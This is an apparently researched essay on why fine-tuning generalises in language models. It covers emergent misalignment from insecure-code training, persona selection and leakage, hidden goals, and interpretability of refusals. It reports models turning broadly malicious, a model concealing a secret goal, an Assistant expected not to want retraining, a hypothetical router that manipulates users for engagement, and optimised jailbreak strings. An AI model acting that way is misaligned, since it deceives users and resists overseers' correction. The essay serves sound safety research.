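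In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) suggests that the training method causes much of the spread from insecure code to broader misalignment. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent changes it can make. Cundy hypothesizes that when few changes are available, it is easier for training to make the model malicious in general than to teach it insecure coding as a separate skill. He tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at a rank of about 50.

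This is compatible with persona selection, since simulating a character the model already knows may be the easiest way to fit the data. But the persona-selection rule doesn't include rank. If training on the same examples spreads to other traits more at some ranks than at others, something besides the links between traits must also affect how far a change spreads.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeats the GPT-4o experiment and proposes a different explanation, that the training weakened the model's restraint without giving it a malicious character. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory and set up a network of "empathy centers". A model without restraint might give cruel, kind or merely strange answers, whereas a malicious one should mostly give cruel answers.

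*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides some evidence against this explanation. The study found emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training, which had less restraint for the training to remove. It also found internal features for misaligned characters, one of which controlled the effect more strongly than the others. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, so it isn't limited to imitating written examples. Reinforcement learning is closer to preference fine-tuning, though the training signal in this study did not come from human judgements about conduct.

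Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, thinks the model is most likely playing a role. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, he points out that when OpenAI replicated the work, the model wrote in its reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona". This is some evidence for his view, but a model's written reasoning may not describe what caused its behaviour.

### Would the opposite result also have counted as support?

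One commenter complained that most of the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model* would have fitted its account whichever way the results came out, and gave insecure code as an example. If training on insecure code had left the model harmless, Marks and colleagues could have said that secure code is hard to write, that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained, and that the account therefore predicts no malice. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance instead of explanations made afterwards.

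Sam Marks, who published the post, replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. By his estimate, about a sixth of them insert a command that nobody asked for, which lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. In another example, an app for patients' insurance details uses a function to load whatever users send, although the function's documentation warns against this. The model fills in only a few lines of a template, and those lines always contain a flaw. Marks said he wouldn't have treated a harmless model as strong evidence against the account, but that it would have been "insane" to treat it as evidence in favour.

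The first half of that reply is mathematically consistent, though it may look like an attempt to have it both ways. If emergent misalignment had a probability of 0.3 under persona selection and 0.03 under a rival account, seeing it would multiply the odds of persona selection over the rival by 10. Not seeing it would multiply them by 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, which is only weak evidence against persona selection. But this defence would carry much weight only if Marks had stated such probabilities beforehand, and the commenter complains that he didn't.

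The commenter was not persuaded about the code either, because careless programmers make these mistakes every day and vastly outnumber malicious ones. A model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would therefore fit the account, while a malicious model would count against it by implying that nearly everyone who writes insecure code is malicious. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to dismiss, because a null result there would fit the account only if some modern subculture used old bird names often enough to outweigh all the nineteenth-century text.

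Marks answered that researchers should look at how much fine-tuning changes the model's rate of malicious behaviour. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning removes the effect of how rare malicious people are. He added that broadly malicious behaviour is still quite rare in the models trained on insecure code.

A small calculation shows that both have a point. Suppose one speaker in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious speakers are ten times as likely as others to write code like this. After one example, the share of malicious speakers rises to about one in 1,000. The model is still harmless about 99.9% of the time, as the commenter expected, but it is malicious about ten times as often, as Marks expected.

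Tuning uses far more than one example, though, which is a problem for the strong form of conditioning. Five independent examples of this kind would multiply the odds that the speaker is malicious by 100,000, raising the probability to about 91%. If the model still rarely behaves maliciously after training on a whole dataset of insecure code, some other hypothesis about the speaker must fit the data better.

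A hopeless programmer is an obvious candidate. Someone malicious might plant a flaw in only half of their code to avoid getting caught, while a hopeless programmer might leave one in all of it. Ten flawed examples would then raise the odds of a hopeless programmer relative to a malicious one by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The relevant figure is therefore how malicious people are if they insert a flaw every time, and neither Marks nor the commenter had measured it.

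A researcher could use a base model to estimate how strongly it associates insecure code with hostility. One prompt would show a programmer completing twenty code templates, each with a security flaw, and then answering questions about power and other people. A second prompt would show secure completions followed by the same questions. If the answers were no more hostile after the flawed code, persona selection would predict that fine-tuning on such code would not cause emergent misalignment. If it did, that would count against persona selection. The base model's training text should end before February 2025, when *Emergent Misalignment* appeared, because later text discusses the link between insecure code and malicious AI.

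### Whose traits, and in which model?

The persona-selection rule is about links between traits that the model has learned. These may come from fiction as well as from real people, so measuring links only in real people could miss some of them. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", which a survey of real people's secrets would not have predicted but which is a stock example of an AI's goal in writing about AI takeover. The researchers think it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this answer.

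The links may also differ from one model to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, a different team from the one behind LIMA, measured how a description of a person changes a model's answers. Each prompt contained a short description, a situation and a choice between two answers, A and B. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and recorded

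persona effect = log-odds of A with one value of the attribute − log-odds of A with another

The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of checkpoints from before and after training, all from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training strengthens or weakens every persona effect by the same factor. They compared one shared multiplier with a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and task, fitting both on 181 questions and testing them on 45 new ones. The separate multipliers predicted the new answers significantly better in Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5, though the gain was modest. In Olmo 3, the typical prediction error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of Olmo 3's 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task.

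Preference fine-tuning had a more uniform effect. In OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the researchers measured how much of the change at each stage a single multiplier could explain. The multiplier left 63% to 97% of the error that comes from assuming no change for supervised fine-tuning, but only 22% to 31% for DPO. Smaller changes can be easier to approximate this way, but in Olmo 3 the two stages changed the persona effects by similar amounts. Supervised fine-tuning seems to rearrange the model's responses to descriptions of people, while DPO seems mostly to rescale them.

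These measurements concern characters described in a prompt, so they don't show whether DPO changed the Assistant's own traits. They do suggest that links measured at a supervised checkpoint will still hold reasonably well during DPO, but that links measured in the base model may have changed before DPO starts.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a pattern learned from one model could help predict another. They took the multipliers from each pair of checkpoints, adjusted their overall strength, and applied them to the other six pairs. In 40 of the 42 combinations, this predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the target model. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 share a base model, yet neither one's pattern gave a significant advantage in predicting the other, so a shared base model isn't enough to make training change persona effects in the same way. The transferred patterns still outperformed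 versions with shuffled attributes, which shows that they contained some information about the target models.

Rewording the prompt also caused error. The multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across wordings, mostly because of their shared average. After the researchers subtracted that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country where the person lived, often caused less error.

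In a separate comparison with human surveys, the checkpoint that responded more strongly to personas sometimes gave answers less like those of real people. Adjusting the models' confidence removed most of this problem, but the models still ranked some groups in the wrong order. An experiment on tuning should therefore use the links between traits found in the model itself, and use survey data separately to check whether the model represents people accurately.

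### Predicting the spread before preference tuning

A preregistered experiment would answer the commenter's objection, because the researchers would publish their predictions before training anything. It could use a harmless trait, such as advising people to get up early:

1. Start from a supervised checkpoint. Choose 30 other traits, such as recommending exercise, filing taxes early or trusting official advice, and write 200 questions for each that don't mention sleep.
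2. Have the checkpoint answer these questions as a person who has recommended early rising on ten occasions, and then as a person who has recommended sleeping late on ten occasions. The difference in how often a trait appears is its link to early rising. Repeat this in five wordings, and drop any trait whose link changes sign.
3. If the pretraining text is public, look for the same links among forum users with long posting histories.
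4. Publish a predicted change for each trait, along with the result that would count as a failure.
5. Run DPO on pairs of responses that match in length, tone and quality and differ only in whether they recommend getting up early. Use several random seeds. Train other copies on the same pairs with the preferences reversed, and others with the preferences shuffled.
6. Measure how much each trait changes from its rate before DPO.

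The ten occasions in the second step matter because of the hopeless programmer. Tuning shows the model someone who behaves the same way repeatedly, and who may differ from someone who behaved that way once.

Under conditioning over speakers, the predicted change is

change in the other trait = change in the trained trait × link

Suppose the checkpoint recommends exercise 80% of the time when prompted to answer as an early riser and 55% of the time as a late sleeper, a link of 25 points. If DPO raises the share of answers that advise getting up early from 50% to 90%, the share that recommend exercise should rise by 0.4 × 25, or 10 points. This formula assumes that the early risers and late sleepers in the prompts resemble the speakers that tuning makes more or less likely.

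The researchers can then plot the measured changes against the predicted ones. Conditioning over speakers predicts a line with a slope of about 1. Persona selection predicts that the two will rise together but doesn't specify the slope. Superficial alignment and conditioning over responses both predict that the measured changes will stay near zero, however strong the links are, because the pairs don't differ in style or in anything related to the other traits. If 30 predicted changes were unrelated to the measured ones, their correlation would be above 0.36 or below -0.36 only about 5% of the time, so the researchers could commit to treating any correlation below 0.36 as a failure to support persona selection.

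The new-learning explanation predicts that changes will spread according to how similar the tasks are. The researchers should therefore publish a second set of predictions based on how similar the test questions are to the training prompts. The most useful traits to test would be those on which the two sets disagree. If the trained trait is early rising, for example, advice about mattresses is related to sleep but reveals little about character, while filing taxes early is unrelated to sleep but may well go with early rising in people.

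Compared with planting a link in pretraining documents, this design requires no new pretraining and can cover many traits at once, but it gives researchers less control over why two traits go together. Researchers should also repeat the training at several LoRA ranks and with all the weights free to change. If the order of the traits stays the same while the size of the changes varies, the links would explain which other traits change, and Cundy's constraint would help explain by how much.

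### Does the change reach other speakers?

The persona-selection rule describes how the Assistant will change, but tuning may also affect what the model writes as other characters. The coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest sign of this. Although the model was continuing the user's message, it favoured the coin result that led to its preferred task (by 88% to 1% in one case), and its base model didn't. A habit of guessing heads can't explain this, because Marks and colleagues assigned each task to heads in some messages and to tails in others.

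Most text outside a conversation shows no such influence. Without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a code file and continued the file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues say this is typical and count it as evidence against the view that the tuned model has strong goals of its own behind the Assistant, because such goals should appear in all kinds of text.

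Extremely harmful material is an exception. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again with no conversation around it, the model changed the subject every time.

This second result suggests a simple explanation for the first. In the published coin-flip example, the unwanted task was to help poison a city's water supply. A model that has learned to avoid all harmful text might favour the other side of the coin without any broader preference about tasks. A better test would use two harmless tasks that the model likes to different degrees, such as writing a poem and reformatting a long table.

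If the effect persisted, several explanations would remain. The model could have preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It could have learned to expect stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits could have spread to other characters the model writes, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". In that case, the rule would have to cover changes that spread from one character to others, as well as from one trait to others within the same character.

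Leakage could happen if all the characters depend on the same internal machinery for preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such machinery in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and gave every task a score that fitted the choices. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the scores. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

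Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the default Assistant's choices, then prompted Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the evil character's scores. The actual correlation was +0.243. That accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but the change of sign shows that the probe was detecting something about the current character's preferences. The researchers trained probes on seven characters in all, and every probe did better on each of the other six characters than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

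Steering gave a stronger result. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over six characters, reversing the steering moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. Adding the direction during open-ended writing seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "what the current speaker favours", which differs between characters.

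Such a shared direction doesn't by itself make the Assistant's tastes spread to other characters. Tuning could change which tasks the Assistant favours without changing the evil character's list. For the tastes to spread, the model would have to keep using the Assistant's list when it writes as someone else, and the coin flips may show that it does. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters, which is some evidence against the idea that the model has hidden goals of its own. But their main experiments used prompts to create characters in fully tuned models, and the choices still came from the model's own replies rather than the user's messages.

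Neither study shows whether preference fine-tuning causes the leakage. Researchers could run the coin-flip test on each of Olmo 3's public checkpoints, using harmless tasks and measuring preferences separately at each stage. If the bias in the user's message appeared only after DPO, preference fine-tuning would have changed more than the Assistant. In the experiment on early rising, they could also have the model write the user's messages and the dialogue in short stories. Persona selection without leakage predicts that the Assistant will start recommending early mornings but the people in the stories will sleep as late as before.

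## How detailed would a complete explanation have to be?

Researchers can use the persona-selection rule to predict which traits tuning will change without referring to individual neurons. Some consider that a sufficient explanation as long as the predictions come true. Others want to know which parts of the network produce the behaviour, because otherwise they can't tell in advance where the predictions will fail.

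### Levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why, such as a cash register adding up prices. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. The implementation level covers the hardware or software that carries out those steps, such as the cogs or transistors inside the register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods from cognitive science suited to each level can also help explain language models.

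Tuning can be explained at five levels of detail, which only partly match Marr's three levels. A rule that predicts behaviour and a description of the output distribution both belong to the computational level, because neither requires looking inside the model. Features and directions belong to the algorithmic level. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. It spans the algorithmic and implementation levels, because it describes both an algorithm and where the network carries it out. The weights belong only to the implementation level.

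Training dynamics, the sequence of changes that led to the final weights, explain how the model came to work as it does. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) separates analysis of a trained network from analysis of the learning process that produced it, and notes that some earlier researchers applied Marr's levels to the learning process.

The table gives an invented explanation at each level for why an assistant declines a harmful request.

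| Level | Explanation of the refusal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for behaviour | The Assistant declines requests that would help someone do serious harm | How often it declines borderline requests, and which odd prompts break the rule |
| Output distribution | Tuning raised the probability of refusing this prompt from 20% to 95%, as the reward formula predicts | Why the same training changed answers to other prompts |
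| Features and directions | A feature for dangerous requests becomes active, and strengthening it makes refusals more likely | What activates the feature, and how its activity leads to particular words |
| Circuits and weights | Certain neurons detect the danger, and certain connections raise the probability of "I can't" | Why training produced this circuit, and whether others could do the same job |
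| Training dynamics | Certain preference pairs strengthened those connections early in training | What the finished model will do with a very unfamiliar prompt |

The explanation based on the output distribution is the most exact. A rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 95% multiplies the odds of refusing by 76. If all refusals get one reward and all other answers get another, then by the formula the two rewards must differ by 4.3β.

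Features can signal a change in behaviour before it happens. Anthropic found that a persona vector becomes active before the model responds, so it predicts which persona the model is about to adopt. In work on the Assistant Axis, Anthropic also limited how far a model's activity could drift from the Assistant, which kept its behaviour stable in situations that would otherwise have led to harmful answers. Emotional conversations are one known cause of this drift, but we can't tell from the direction alone which other conversations will cause it.

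### Which conflicts between the accounts are real?

Conditioning over responses describes only the output distribution. Superficial alignment also starts with the output distribution, and describes which words change. Persona selection is mainly a rule for behaviour, but it includes the claim that features for characters drive that behaviour. Elicitation combines claims about what the base model can do and about tuning reusing existing mechanisms. Conditioning over speakers describes an algorithm for estimating who is speaking. The new-learning alternative describes circuits and how training builds them.

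Some explanations that seem to conflict are compatible because they describe different levels. Studies of DPO in GPT-2 found small changes spread across many neurons. This is compatible with persona selection, because any change of character has to consist of changes to weights, and persona selection doesn't require those changes to be concentrated in one place. The reward formula and persona selection can also both be right about refusals if the formula gives the odds of a refusal on training prompts and the persona explains how the change spreads to other prompts. Elicitation and new learning can both be right if tuning builds new connections between existing features.

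*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The assistant's denial that it knows about the 2024 Olympics could come from a lying character or from a switch between characters. These two explanations are incompatible at the level of features, even if they predict all the same answers.

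Accounts can also conflict over behaviour. Whatever the circuits look like, persona selection and the strong form of superficial alignment make conflicting predictions about whether training a model to recommend early rising could change its advice about taxes. If the advantage of early comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is real, it conflicts with the strong form of conditioning at every level of explanation.

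### Criteria for enough detail

A good explanation should predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried. Suppose a model refuses because a feature for dangerous requests is active. If a researcher artificially activates that feature while the model reads a request for a bread recipe, the model should refuse that too. Someone who had only memorised a list of past refusals could not predict this.

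The parts named in the explanation should also be sufficient to cause the behaviour. Showing that the behaviour weakens when they are disabled is not enough. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their values were nearly the same on every question. The model seems to have relied on them for a constant signal that carried no information about any particular city.

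A study of refusals could go wrong in the same way. If disabling some neurons stops a model from refusing, the neurons may detect danger, or the model may depend on their constant signal to work properly. Replacing their values with values from harmless requests would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the neurons detect danger, the model should then refuse less often.

Brevity matters because a model's weights already meet the other two criteria. They predict the result of every intervention and are sufficient for every behaviour, but the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a highly complex abstraction is of little use when the network can serve as its own causal model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task's complexity as a length in bits, and the length of an explanation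 could be measured in bits too.

How detailed an explanation should be depends on the questions people need it to answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler substitute for the network, and judges it by how well it answers a chosen range of questions. Suppose a one-sentence persona rule correctly predicts the response to 95% of ordinary requests but only 5% of attacks designed to get around refusals. A description of the network's features, a hundred times as long as the rule, correctly predicts the response to 95% of ordinary requests and 90% of attacks. If one request in 100 is an attack, the two explanations are right about 94% and 95% of the time, so the longer one adds little. If half the requests are attacks, as in a security team's test prompts, they are right 50% and 92.5% of the time.

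### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides a way to check whether a network follows some simple program. Roughly, a program is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this idea as a theoretical foundation for the search for understandable algorithms inside networks.

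Suppose someone proposes that a model decides whether to refuse by using two yes-or-no variables, "dangerous topic" and "bad intent", and refuses only if both are "yes". Consider two requests:

- **Cleaning products:** "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? I want to keep my children safe." The topic is dangerous but the intent is good, so the model answers.
- **Party games:** "I want my brother to have a miserable party. Which games are the dullest?" The intent is bad but the topic is harmless, so the model answers.

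The researcher runs the model on the request about party games and records the activations thought to represent bad intent. The researcher then runs it on the request about cleaning products, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. Both variables in the program are now "yes", so the model should refuse. The model answered both original requests, so the swap can't have copied a refusal from one to the other. A refusal would therefore suggest that the model combines the two pieces of information as the program does.

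Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of requests. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the program predicts. If 870 out of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 87%.

Yavuz did a simpler swap in three base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then started their answers with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases. Swapping 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. But activations from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general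 disruption. An experiment on refusals would need the same control.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to causal abstraction because a program either is or isn't an abstraction of a network, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. This is a fair criticism of the strict definition, but the version developed by Geiger and colleagues allows degrees of faithfulness, and an accuracy of 87% is already a partial result. A persona-level account will probably need this flexibility, since even its proponents expect exceptions.

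### When several explanations pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another can check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Both programs always give the same output but go through different intermediate steps.

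One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring the simplest explanation eliminated the ambiguity.

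The test becomes meaningless if researchers can match variables to activations in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such mappings reached 100% accuracy on a language task even though the models' weights were random. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the choice of mapping to an older philosophical debate over whether, under a loose enough definition, nearly any physical system runs nearly any program.

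Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result but assumes that the network stores information linearly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a further safeguard, which is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If a method finds a "harm detector" in a random network, finding one in an assistant is little evidence that the assistant has one. The paper takes its name from a study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

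Some of these results are weaker evidence against mechanistic explanation than others. XOR networks are far smaller than language models, and different circuits may be partial views of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied how five Pythia language models that had only been pretrained copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but connections found for one group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests correctly detected the difference.

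*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on different variants of the same task. The circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs, which suggests that a model can use different mechanisms for what people consider a single task. Refusing a request for a bomb recipe and refusing to write a threatening letter might likewise involve different circuits.

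Finding different refusal circuits in a model before and after preference fine-tuning with DPO wouldn't prove that the training had built a new mechanism, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits even when they repeated the search under the same conditions. Researchers should search each checkpoint several times and test whether the circuits from one also work in the other. If they do, the difference in structure is probably unimportant.

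Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. This is a good defence when two explanations predict the same result for every intervention that matters. It fails if one predicts that removing a feature will stop refusals and the other that it won't.

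### Can a persona-level account be enough?

Supporters of persona-level accounts can point to their practical value. Marks and colleagues argue that if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful questions, one can predict that it also won't want developers to retrain it to answer them. One couldn't predict this from a list of the neurons involved in refusals. Marks and colleagues also have the informal impression that the account didn't get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) supports the view that lower-level mechanisms aren't automatically more important or more real. The best level of explanation depends largely on what researchers want to achieve.

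Critics can reply that a persona-level account doesn't let us predict where it will break down. Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests, and nothing about the Assistant's character suggests that such strings should have this effect. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network that distort its simulation of the Assistant. They add that researchers choose these strings to make the response begin with words of agreement, and that one would expect the character to comply after such an opening.

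This explains the rest of the response fairly well, but not why that particular string produces the opening words. The researchers found the string by using the network's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. Someone who knew only the Assistant's character could not have found it, so the critics are right about this case.

Even researchers who know a circuit may not be able to predict when it will fail. In the comparison of task variants, most pairs had at least one circuit that stopped working on a closely related task. Redundancy also makes failures hard to predict. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, Yavuz found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each change it alone. If refusals have similar backups, a researcher could disable one complete refusal circuit and see no change in behaviour.

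*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that full understanding requires analysis at all three of Marr's levels, though a single study may not be able to cover them. For refusals, a reasonable compromise is to use the persona to predict ordinary behaviour, monitor the features behind the persona for signs of trouble, and study circuits where the predictions fail. A developer who wants a guarantee against every possible attack would need much more detail, and no current method provides it.

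### Would knowing the Assistant leave anything surprising?

Marks and colleagues propose testing completeness by asking, if we fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs, goals and intentions, "would we ever be surprised by how the AI assistant ..." Some surprises would only reflect the model's limited ability. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was combining two incompatible versions of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions because they look like tricks, and one who knows the answer.

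Other surprises would come from goals that don't belong to the Assistant. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to change characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole pursues the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants it. Marks and colleagues call this the router view, because a simple mechanism chooses between characters. They also consider that a model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. Even someone who knew the Assistant's present intentions perfectly couldn't predict this from them, because the character doesn't plan to change.

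Researchers can use the question as a test only if they fix the description of the Assistant in advance. Otherwise they could explain a surprise by adding a trait such as "complies when it sees this string". They also need to distinguish errors in the description from chance. Suppose an assistant refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time. Even if the description predicts that rate correctly, nobody can use it to tell which requests the assistant will refuse, and each outcome carries 0.47 bits of surprise on average. If the description predicts 90% but the assistant refuses only 10% of the time, the average is 3.0 bits. The extra 2.5 bits measure the error in the description.

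Researchers could measure this excess on ordinary requests, attacks and long tasks, before and after preference fine-tuning. If it was close to zero everywhere, the persona-level account would be complete for predicting behaviour under the conditions tested. It could still be wrong about the mechanism, as in the Olympics example. A detector trained on the internal activity of lying characters should detect a lying character but might miss a switch between characters, so a developer relying on it would need to know which of the two the model had learned.
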